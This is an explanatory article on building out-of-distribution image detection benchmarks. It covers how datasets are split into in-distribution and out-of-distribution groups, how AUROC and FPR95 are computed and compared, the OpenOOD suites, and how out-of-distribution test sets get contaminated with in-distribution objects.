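# Dividing image datasets into in-distribution and out-of-distribution groups for benchmarks

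## What an out-of-distribution image benchmark measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image benchmark tests detectors, which are programs that flag images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. It contains in-distribution (ID) images, which the detector should accept, and OOD images, which it should flag. The benchmark's builder usually takes both from existing datasets and decides on the grouping, which is the assignment of each dataset, or of classes within a dataset, to ID or OOD.

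Benchmarks commonly start from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on these photographs has one output per class, so it gives even a photograph of an apple one of the ten names. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs f_1 to f_10 into ten positive numbers that add up to 1. The i-th number is exp(f_i) divided by the sum of all ten exponentials. People often treat the largest of these numbers as the classifier's confidence.

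A classifier's largest softmax probability can be high even for images unlike its training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and this probability averaged 91%. But they also found that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones the classifier gets right, so it can rank images even when its absolute value is misleading. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection" and with reusing existing datasets as OOD data. Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary datasets.

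A detector needs a score and a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite, writes the score of an image x as S(x) and the threshold as λ. The detector flags x when S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise, so a higher score means "more OOD". A higher maximum softmax probability means "less OOD", so one can subtract it from 1 to get the score. If the classifier's top probability is 0.72 for the apple and 0.97 for a dog, the apple scores 0.28 and the dog 0.03, and any threshold between the two flags the apple and accepts the dog.

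### Out of which distribution

The apple is OOD only because none of the ten classes the classifier learned includes apples. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, has an apple class, so the same photograph is ID for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. In a single paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the CIFAR-10 photographs as ID data, with pictures of scenery as the OOD data, and also used black-and-white versions of them as OOD data for a classifier of handwritten digits.

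The ID dataset also determines which images must be removed from the OOD dataset. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the suite, used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, as OOD data for both CIFAR datasets. It had to remove 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset, and 2,502 images when CIFAR-100 was.

Zhang and colleagues remark that existing work, including the founding papers, lacks a formal definition of OOD data, and they supply one. Their definition compares two distributions over pairs of an image and its label, one of which is the reference. The other is OOD relative to the reference if, for every share δ between 0 and 1, some region of pairs holds more than δ of the other distribution's probability and less than any positive amount of the reference distribution's. In their example, a car is OOD relative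 to a dataset of animals because the pair of a car image and the label "car" has zero density in the animal distribution.

Read literally, this definition is very broad. If every training photograph is in colour, black-and-white photographs of dogs fall where the reference distribution has no probability, so they would count as OOD. For image classification, Zhang and colleagues instead treat the classifier's classes as ID labels and all other labels as OOD, so a black-and-white photograph of a dog stays ID if the classifier has a dog class. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that what "distribution" refers to has to depend on the application, and that for most machine-learning tasks it should refer to the labels.

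### Changes in content and changes in look

The car is an example of semantic shift, the standard term for test data that contain classes absent from the ID data. The black-and-white dog is an example of covariate shift, in which only the look of the images changes, such as the style, the camera or the resolution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a difference between training and test data in P(X), the distribution of images X, while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels Y for a given image, stays the same.

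*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. A system faces a semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle for the first time. It faces a covariate shift when it is used at night, because the categories may be familiar but its performance could well drop. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two axes give four cases.

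| Image | Class among the ten? | Look like the training data? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new dog photograph from CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | ID |
| A blurry dog photograph | Yes | No | Covariate-shifted ID |
| An apple from CIFAR-100 | No | Yes | Near-OOD |
| A handwritten digit | No | No | Far-OOD |

The meaning of "semantic shift" varies between authors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it as a change over time in the distribution of labels, which would also cover a test set with the same classes in different proportions. Image benchmarks use the term only for the appearance of new classes, because a classifier has no correct label for an image from a new class but can still label a dog correctly when dogs become more common.

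Near-OOD data closely resemble the ID data and far-OOD data plainly differ from them, but researchers have separated the two groups in different ways. In the first OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues classed datasets with only a semantic shift as near-OOD and those that also had an obvious covariate shift as far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues found content hard to use as a criterion for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well detectors did on them. Under that second rule, near-OOD data are harder to detect by definition.

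When datasets are grouped by content, a detector can find near-OOD images easier to detect than far-OOD ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID, Zhang and colleagues measured the largest-softmax-probability detector at 80.27% on the near-OOD datasets and 77.76% on the far-OOD ones, where higher is better. "Near" therefore describes the images, and their difficulty for a given detector has to be measured separately.

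### The roles of the images

A benchmark needs at least three sets of images, and often a fourth. The classifier learns its classes from the ID training images. The ID test images are new to the classifier but come from the same source, and are used to measure how often the detector wrongly flags an ID image as OOD. The test OOD images are used to measure how often it fails to flag an OOD image. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, its standard split provides 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the OOD images come from elsewhere.

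The fourth set is the tuning OOD images. Many detectors have constants that someone must choose before the test. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, a detector with two such constants. The temperature T divides the raw outputs before the softmax. The other constant, ε, sets the size of a small change to the image's pixels that raises the top softmax probability, and can raise it more for ID images than for OOD ones. They tried all 210 combinations of ten values of T and 21 of ε, and kept the one that mistook the fewest OOD images for ID in a held-out set of 1,000. Other detectors are trained directly on OOD images. In both cases the images have shaped the detector, so its score on similar images can overstate how well it will do on unfamiliar ones.

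### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

A test set of eight images might have four ID images, with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD images, with scores 4, 5, 7 and 8. The detector is good, but it scores one ID image higher than two of the OOD images.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. Four OOD images and four ID images form 16 pairs. The OOD images with scores 4 and 5 each score higher than three ID images, and those with scores 7 and 8 each score higher than all four. So 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

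The name comes from a second way to compute the number, as the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images flagged (vertical) against the share of ID images flagged (horizontal) as the threshold falls from the top. The images with scores 8 and 7 take the curve up to 1/2. The ID image with score 6 moves it right to 1/4. The scores 5 and 4 take it up to 1, and the remaining three ID images move it right to 1. The area under the curve is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.875 again. Only the order of the scores matters, so changing the 8 to 800 would not change the area.

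FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images. Lower is better. With four ID images, accepting three would be only 75%, so the detector has to accept all four, including the one with score 6. The threshold must therefore be above 6, and it should be no higher than 7 to accept as few OOD images as possible. The detector then also accepts the OOD images with scores 4 and 5, so FPR95 is 2/4 = 0.5.

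Liang and colleagues use this definition, with ID images as the positive class, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it. Other papers treat OOD images as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. On the eight toy images, the threshold must then drop to 4 to catch every OOD image, so the ID image with score 6 becomes a false alarm and FPR95 is 1/4 = 0.25. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers with different conventions refer to one another without mentioning the difference. FPR95 values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers define it the same way. AUROC does not have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping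 the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

AUROC and FPR95 can also disagree about what is hard. Liang and colleagues tested the largest-softmax-probability detector on a CIFAR-100 classifier with two kinds of OOD data:

| OOD data | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 83.2% | 88.3% |

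The noise is easier to detect when measured by AUROC but harder when measured by FPR95. This happens when most noise images score higher than a typical ID image but lower than the highest-scoring 5% of ID images. Someone who plans to run a detector at a strict threshold will care more about the second column.

Neither number depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose that 1 image in 100 is OOD and the detector accepts exactly 95% of ID images with an FPR95 of 0.5. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 50 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images. About one flag in eleven is therefore correct, which a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images would not show.

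### Detection and generalisation

OOD generalisation, a neighbouring field, works with the same kinds of shift but aims to classify unfamiliar images correctly rather than flag them. This is possible only if the classifier knows the image's class. In their survey, Yang and colleagues call detection and generalisation complementary, and say that when new classes appear and known classes also look different, a model should detect the new classes and still recognise the known ones.

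The aims conflict when ID images are covariate-shifted. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the same 1,000 classes to the ID side of an ImageNet-1K benchmark, a setting known as full-spectrum detection. Against near-OOD data, the AUROC of the largest-softmax-probability detector fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current detectors are likely to flag familiar objects for looking different. They consider this a fault because a person would still call a blurry dog a dog, and because a flag normally stops the classifier from giving an answer that might have been right.

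Others count such a flag as a success. PyTorch-OOD, a software library for the same task, treats corrupted and restyled ImageNet images as OOD. Medicine offers a practical reason to do so. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the covariates, and treats a scan as something to detect if it differs from every training scan in one of them. Yang and colleagues also allow for this in their survey, since a model used in high-risk or privacy-sensitive work may have to refuse everything that departs from its training data.

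The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also gives some support to the cautious side. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 54.35% when the ID side was enlarged, so many of the answers that a flag would have withheld were wrong. Whether a blurry dog belongs on the ID side depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and who deals with the flagged images. The benchmark's builder has to decide this before AUROC or FPR95 can be interpreted.

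Benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation and OOD detection divide datasets in similar ways. Generalisation researchers often train a model on several datasets and test it on the one left out (a leave-one-domain-out test), and a detection benchmark can use the same division. A model succeeds at generalisation if it labels the left-out images correctly, and at detection if it gives them a high OOD score. The groupings that follow are for detection.

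## The ways to divide five datasets, and what each costs

A pool of five datasets is small enough to work through every grouping by hand. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, and Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, both tested detectors on this one:

| Dataset | Contents | Images |
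|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes, from apples to tractors | 60,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers in street-level photographs | 99,289 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces | 202,599 |
| Describable Textures (DTD) | Textures that fill the image, such as striped, cracked or woven ones | 5,640 |

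The totals for SVHN and CelebA are sums of the splits listed in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022). The full SVHN dataset is larger. Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced it with over 600,000 labelled digits in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). DTD, which many benchmarks call Textures, has 120 key images for each of 47 texture words. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues collected it from the web for *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2014).

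CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most similar pair in the pool. According to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, both are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Their classes do not overlap, but some are similar. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from its automobile and truck classes. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) reproduces the OpenOOD lists, in which each is near-OOD for the other, and SVHN and DTD are far-OOD for both.

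CIFAR-100 also overlaps with CelebA, because its classes include baby, boy, girl, man and woman. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) starts from 200 OOD datasets and drops 53 of them, including several collections of faces, when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset. By the same rule, CelebA is not clean OOD data for CIFAR-100, since a detector that accepts a celebrity's face as a woman would be marked wrong even though "woman" is a CIFAR-100 class.

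The images also differ in size, and a builder has to remove that difference before using any grouping. Heng and colleagues used a model that takes 64 by 64 pixel images. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and shrank the CelebA images to that size, only the CIFAR-10 images became blurry, and the detector separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.999. When they instead shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels first, so that both datasets were enlarged in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502, almost exactly chance.

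### Counting the groupings

Each of n datasets can go on the ID side or the OOD side, which gives 2^n groupings. Two of these are useless because they put every dataset on the same side, so there is either no OOD data to detect or no ID data to train on. That leaves 2^n − 2 groupings, or 30 for five datasets.

A k-versus-m split puts k datasets together on the ID side and m on the OOD side. There are C(n, k) such splits, the number of ways to choose k datasets from n. A full rotation runs all of them and normally requires training a new ID model for each. A comparison sets the test images of one ID dataset against those of one OOD dataset, so each split contains k × m comparisons and a full rotation contains C(n, k) × k × m. The counts below are calculated from these formulas.

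| Type of split | ID models in a full rotation | Comparisons per split | Comparisons in a full rotation | Times each dataset is on the ID side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-four | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Two-versus-three | 10 | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| Three-versus-two | 10 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Four-versus-one | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

Five datasets form only 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of an ID dataset and an OOD dataset, so the 60 comparisons in the three-versus-two rotation include each pair three times. The other two ID datasets differ each time. For example, CIFAR-10 as ID is compared with CIFAR-100 as OOD once when SVHN and CelebA are also ID, once with SVHN and DTD, and once with CelebA and DTD.

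Training compute grows faster than the number of models, because a model with three ID datasets has more images to learn from than a model with one. The official training sets of the five datasets hold about 338,000 images in all, counting the 1,880 in one of DTD's preset splits. Training every model for one epoch processes those 338,000 images in the one-versus-four rotation and about 2.03 million in the three-versus-two rotation, which is six times as many images for twice as many models.

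### Three together or three in turn

The phrase "three ID datasets" can describe a benchmark with one model that learns all three datasets, or one with three models that learn one each. For example, *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists ImageNet-1K, Food-101 and Oxford-Pets as "three datasets as ID data sources", which on its own could mean either. If the three come from the pool of five, using them together gives one model and 6 comparisons, while using them in turn gives three models and 12 comparisons, because each ID dataset is then compared with the other four.

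Rouzoumka and colleagues use CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the ID dataset, with the other four datasets as OOD each time. This gives 12 of the 20 pairs in a full one-versus-four rotation, and each model has only one ID dataset. Heng and colleagues had used the same 12 pairs two years earlier.

The eight missing pairs are those with CIFAR-100 or DTD as the ID dataset. The protocol therefore tests whether a detector for CIFAR-10 flags CIFAR-100 images, but not the reverse. Researchers commonly leave DTD out of the ID role. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found none that used it as ID data.

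The 12 pairs are also much cheaper than three trained models would suggest. Heng and colleagues point out that detectors based on generative models, which learn to produce images, had usually needed a new model for each ID dataset. Both papers instead keep one diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and leave it unchanged throughout the rotation. The main detector of Rouzoumka and colleagues works in four steps:

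1. Add a little noise to the image and run it through the network once.
2. Record the network's internal activations at two places, and summarise each channel by its mean and standard deviation.
3. Subtract from each of these numbers its average over the ID training images, square the result, and divide it by the variance over the same images.
4. Average the results to get the OOD score.

Only the averages and variances depend on the ID dataset, so using a different dataset as ID doesn't require training the network. Just 100 ID images were enough to estimate them, with an average AUROC of 0.918 compared with 0.916 for the full set. With this kind of detector, ten three-versus-two splits would need ten sets of estimates but no new network.

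Using a fixed network adds another dataset to the benchmark, the one used to train the network. Rouzoumka and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 for their main results, even when SVHN or CelebA was the ID dataset, so they define OOD relative to the images used to compute the averages, regardless of the network's training data. But that training data still affects the scores. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CelebA as OOD, the AUROC for one family of networks rose from 0.468 to 0.957 when a network trained on CelebA replaced the one trained on CIFAR-10. A benchmark that uses a fixed network therefore has to report the network's training data along with the grouping.

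### Which datasets face each other

Two benchmarks with the same ratio of ID to OOD datasets can differ greatly in difficulty. The 12 pairs show this well because every row below is a one-versus-four split. The values are AUROCs for the detector just described, with the CIFAR-10 network, and the averages are calculated from the results of Rouzoumka and colleagues.

| ID dataset | CIFAR-10 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD | CelebA as OOD | DTD as OOD | Average |
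|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.665 | 0.969 | 0.468 | 0.959 | 0.77 |
| SVHN | 0.996 | 0.989 | – | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.999 | – | 0.998 | 0.99 |

A dash marks the cell where a dataset would face itself, so each average covers four values.

The ratio was held fixed, so it cannot explain the gap of 0.22 between CIFAR-10 and the other two ID datasets. Swapping the ID and OOD datasets also makes a large difference. The detector separates CIFAR-10 from CelebA almost perfectly when CelebA is ID, but does slightly worse than chance when CIFAR-10 is ID. This is probably because CIFAR-10's varied photographs produce large variances, so a face does not stand out, while CelebA's faces are so alike that almost any other image does. The counts above therefore treat the two directions as separate comparisons.

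CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is hard for other detectors too. The best version of the detector by Heng and colleagues averaged 0.931 over the 12 pairs, but it scored 0.590 on this one and at least 0.897 on each of the others. Detectors built on classifiers do better. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87 for three of them, but with an FPR95 of 0.51 to 0.52, they still accept about half of the CIFAR-100 images.

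A benchmark contains this contrast only if CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are on opposite sides of the split. This is true of 2 of the 5 one-versus-four splits, those in which one of them is the ID dataset, and 6 of the 10 three-versus-two splits. In the other four three-versus-two splits, both are on the ID side three times and on the OOD side once.

For example, a benchmark could use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID and CelebA and DTD as OOD. Swapping CIFAR-100 with CelebA keeps the three-versus-two ratio but adds the hard contrast between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A result labelled only "three-versus-two" could come from either benchmark. The ratio also has its own effects, since more ID datasets give the detector a broader range of images to accept, but measuring those effects requires tracking which datasets are ID and which are OOD.

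### Five splits instead of ten

A builder who wants three datasets together on the ID side can halve the cost of the full rotation with a cyclic design. Arrange the five datasets in a circle, take three neighbours as ID and the remaining two as OOD, and move one place along for each new split. With the order CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100, CelebA, DTD, the splits are:

| Split | ID datasets | OOD datasets |
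|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 | CelebA, DTD |
| 2 | SVHN, CIFAR-100, CelebA | DTD, CIFAR-10 |
| 3 | CIFAR-100, CelebA, DTD | CIFAR-10, SVHN |
| 4 | CelebA, DTD, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CIFAR-100 |
| 5 | DTD, CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CelebA |

Every dataset is ID three times and OOD twice. The five splits contain 5 × 6 = 30 comparisons, which cover all 20 ordered pairs. The ten ordered pairs of datasets next to each other in the circle occur once each, and the ten ordered pairs of datasets two places apart occur twice each.

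The order of the circle determines which pairs are compared more often. In the order above, CIFAR-10 is two places from both CIFAR-100 and CelebA, so the two contrasts that proved hard in the 12-pair results each occur twice in each direction. CIFAR-100 and CelebA, whose contents overlap, are neighbours and are compared only once in each direction. If CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were neighbours, they would be on opposite sides in only two of the five splits rather than four.

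A plain average over the 30 comparisons would give the repeated pairs double weight. Averaging the two results for each repeated pair first, and then averaging over the 20 pairs, avoids this. The cyclic design also provides less evidence about whether a poor result comes from the pair itself or from the other ID datasets, because each ordered pair occurs with only one or two combinations of those datasets, compared with three in the full rotation.

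The cyclic design saves more models as the number of datasets grows. With ten datasets, a full six-versus-four rotation needs 210 models, while ten cyclic splits still cover every ordered pair. But covering the ordered pairs requires only one ID dataset per split. With five datasets, the full one-versus-four rotation covers all 20 pairs with five models, as the cyclic design does, but uses a third of the training images. The cyclic design is worth the extra training images when the detector will have to accept several kinds of image at once.

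## One dataset as in-distribution, all others as out-of-distribution

Builders of OOD benchmarks commonly fix one dataset as ID and treat all the others as OOD. With five datasets, this gives a single one-versus-four split, so the benchmark needs only one ID model.

### The procedure

Large benchmarks of this kind usually have ImageNet-1K, with its 1.2 million training photographs, as the ID dataset. The procedure is:

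1. Choose the ID dataset.
2. Train a classifier on the ID training images, or download a ready one.
3. Choose the OOD datasets and remove every image that shows one of the ID classes. Comparing class names is quick, but only a look at each image reveals an ID object in the background.
4. Run the detector on the ID test images once and then on each OOD dataset, and compute a separate AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD dataset.
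5. Report these results one by one, and average them only within groups such as near-OOD and far-OOD.

A popular benchmark from the early 2020s uses ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as the out-of-distribution datasets. According to *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), the iNaturalist subset has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species, the Places subset has 9,822 photographs of 50 kinds of scene, and Textures is the full DTD dataset. SUN is another collection of scenes. Huang and Li selected the iNaturalist and Places subsets in 2021, choosing 50 scene categories that ImageNet-1K lacks.

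The results for each OOD dataset have to stay separate because the largest dataset would dominate a pooled result. The AUROC against a pool is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images. For example, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the usual baseline detector, which scores each image by its largest softmax probability, on ImageNet-1K. Its AUROC was 72.1% against SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images, and 80.2% against NINCO, which has 5,879. The plain average is 76.2%, but pooling the images would give 73.0%, close to the result for SSB-hard alone.

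Separate results also show where one detector is better than another. The table compares AUROCs from Long and colleagues for the softmax baseline and ASH, a detector that removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest.

| OOD dataset | Group | Softmax baseline | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| NINCO | Near-OOD | 80.2% | 83.2% |
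| OpenImage-O | Far-OOD | 84.8% | 93.2% |
| iNaturalist | Far-OOD | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Textures | Far-OOD | 82.5% | 96.9% |

ASH improves on the baseline by an average of 10.5 points on the far-OOD datasets but only 2 points on the near-OOD ones, a difference that an average over all five datasets would hide.

### The OpenOOD suites

OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard suites, each with one ID dataset:

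| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Each CIFAR suite therefore has one in-distribution dataset and six OOD datasets, and each ImageNet suite has one and five. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and Places365 is the full scene collection that the smaller Places set comes from. SSB-hard covers 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD. ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so training a classifier on it takes less computation.

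The first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, mostly used small datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with one training run per method. Zhang and colleagues added the ImageNet-200 suite and used three training runs for every suite except ImageNet-1K. They also separated the OOD images used for training and tuning from those used for testing.

Two further suites are the full-spectrum variants of the ImageNet ones. The OOD datasets stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the images added to the ID side:

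- ImageNet-C, with 10,000 images sampled from 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes

The large drop in AUROC on these suites depends partly on how the classifier was trained. SHE, a detector that compares an image with a stored template for each class, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 61.21% on full-spectrum ImageNet-1K. The same detector reached 69.66% with a classifier trained with AugMix, a method that adds distorted copies of the training images.

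The ImageNet-1K suite is still in use in 2026. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested on all five of the suite's OOD datasets. Long and colleagues did the same in the current version of their paper, which cites work from 2026. Neither group used SUN or Places. The small datasets are also still in use. Rouzoumka and colleagues ran 12 CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA pairs in 2026.

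### Ready classifiers and a clear label set

The main practical advantage of a fixed ID dataset is that a classifier trained on it often already exists. Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet-1K training set unchanged so that anyone can test a downloaded classifier on the suite. A post-hoc detector, which works on a finished classifier without changing its weights, then requires no network training. If no classifier is available, training one for the small suites takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR classifiers for 100 epochs on a single graphics card.

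A fixed list of labels also helps determine which OOD images are a fair test. Long and colleagues showed this by training one classifier on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another on the same breeds merged into a single class, "dog", together with 99 other kinds of object. When tested on 26 new breeds, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 74.0% with the breed classifier, but only 51.4%, close to chance, with the merged-class classifier.

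They explain the result with a simplified model in which the images of each ID class i form a Gaussian cloud around a mean μ_i. The differences between the means, such as μ_1 − μ_2, span what they call the Semantic Difference Space, which has at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes. Under their assumptions, training reduces a linear classifier's weights to zero in every direction perpendicular to this space. If the mean of an OOD class differs from the mean of an ID class only in those directions, the classifier gives both classes the same distribution of outputs, and no detector that relies on the outputs can separate them.

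Real networks are nonlinear, and extending the model to them requires further assumptions, such as independent inputs. The model still gives a usable rule. By this rule, a new dog breed is a fair OOD class for ImageNet-1K, which has over 100 dog breeds, but not for CIFAR-10, which has a single "dog" class.

A shared suite makes results comparable only if researchers use it. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the datasets in more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD data. Their suites and public leaderboard are meant to standardize that choice.

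Even within a shared benchmark suite, a ranking of detectors applies only to the ID dataset used to produce it. KNN, which measures an image's distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space, had the best near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, at 90.64%. On ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD AUROC was 71.10%, below the softmax baseline's 76.02%.

### Isolating the effect of training

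When the ID dataset stays fixed, an experimenter can vary something else and measure its effect. Krumpl and colleagues varied the training method across 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. The methods included the original one, heavy image distortion, training against adversarial attacks, and newer recipes for higher accuracy.

They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of the 56 classifiers against eight OOD test sets: the five from the ImageNet-1K suite, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) as extreme cases, and a synthetic set that imitates faults such as a failed camera. This gives 9,408 AUROC values.

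Earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers also detect OOD images better, but several had also changed the architecture or the ID dataset. Krumpl and colleagues kept both fixed and found that the benefit stops at about 76% accuracy, the level reached by the original training method. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.082 beyond it. Because the second correlation is so close to zero, it is better evidence that extra accuracy doesn't help than that it does harm.

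They also divided the variance of the AUROC values among its possible causes. The category of OOD data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34.22%. The particular combination of classifier and detector accounted for 21.05%, far more than either alone. ASH and two similar detectors, SCALE and ReAct, performed best or nearly best with the original training method and often did worse with others. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, lost only 1.74% on average.

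If the ID dataset had varied too, these differences could have come from the images or from the number of classes. Some OOD datasets would also have contained classes that were ID for some of the classifiers. But because of this control, the findings are established for only one ID dataset and one architecture. Krumpl and colleagues made a preliminary check on vision transformers, a newer type of network, which supported their main findings, but they did not try a second ID dataset.

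### ID objects among the OOD images

Removing overlapping classes by name leaves many ID objects in OOD test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of twelve OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, which did not include SUN. Excluding unclear images, they found ID objects in 59.5% of images from Places, 57.0% from Species, a collection of organisms, and 53.4% from SSB-easy. The error for samples of this size is about five percentage points either way.

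Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ID classes under a different name, such as the Places class for hayfields and the ImageNet-1K class for hay. Others belong to a new class but contain an ID object, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture of stripes.

The benchmark then counts correct decisions as errors. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road. ImageNet-1K has a class for poles, so the detector accepted the image with good reason, but the benchmark marked it as a missed OOD image. An older ResNet-50 did not recognise the pole, and its low confidence led the detector to flag the image as OOD, which the benchmark marked as correct.

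ID objects in an OOD dataset worsen the scores of even a detector that makes no other mistakes. Suppose that a share p of the images in an OOD dataset contain ID objects, and that a detector scores these images like ordinary ID images but separates all the others perfectly. Its AUROC is then (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.5 = 1 − p/2. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 95% of the OOD images that contain ID objects, so its FPR95 is 0.95p. The last two columns apply these formulas to the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

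| OOD dataset | Images with ID objects | AUROC of this ideal detector | Its FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD datasets in the ImageNet-1K suite. Images that a good detector should accept may therefore account for part of the near-OOD group's difficulty, including in the study by Krumpl and colleagues.

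Contamination can also distort comparisons between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ID objects from their Places sample, then used a vision transformer to retest the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from the class averages. FPR95 improved by 19.6% for the softmax baseline and by 26.3% for the Mahalanobis detector, so the contaminated sample had understated the Mahalanobis detector's advantage.

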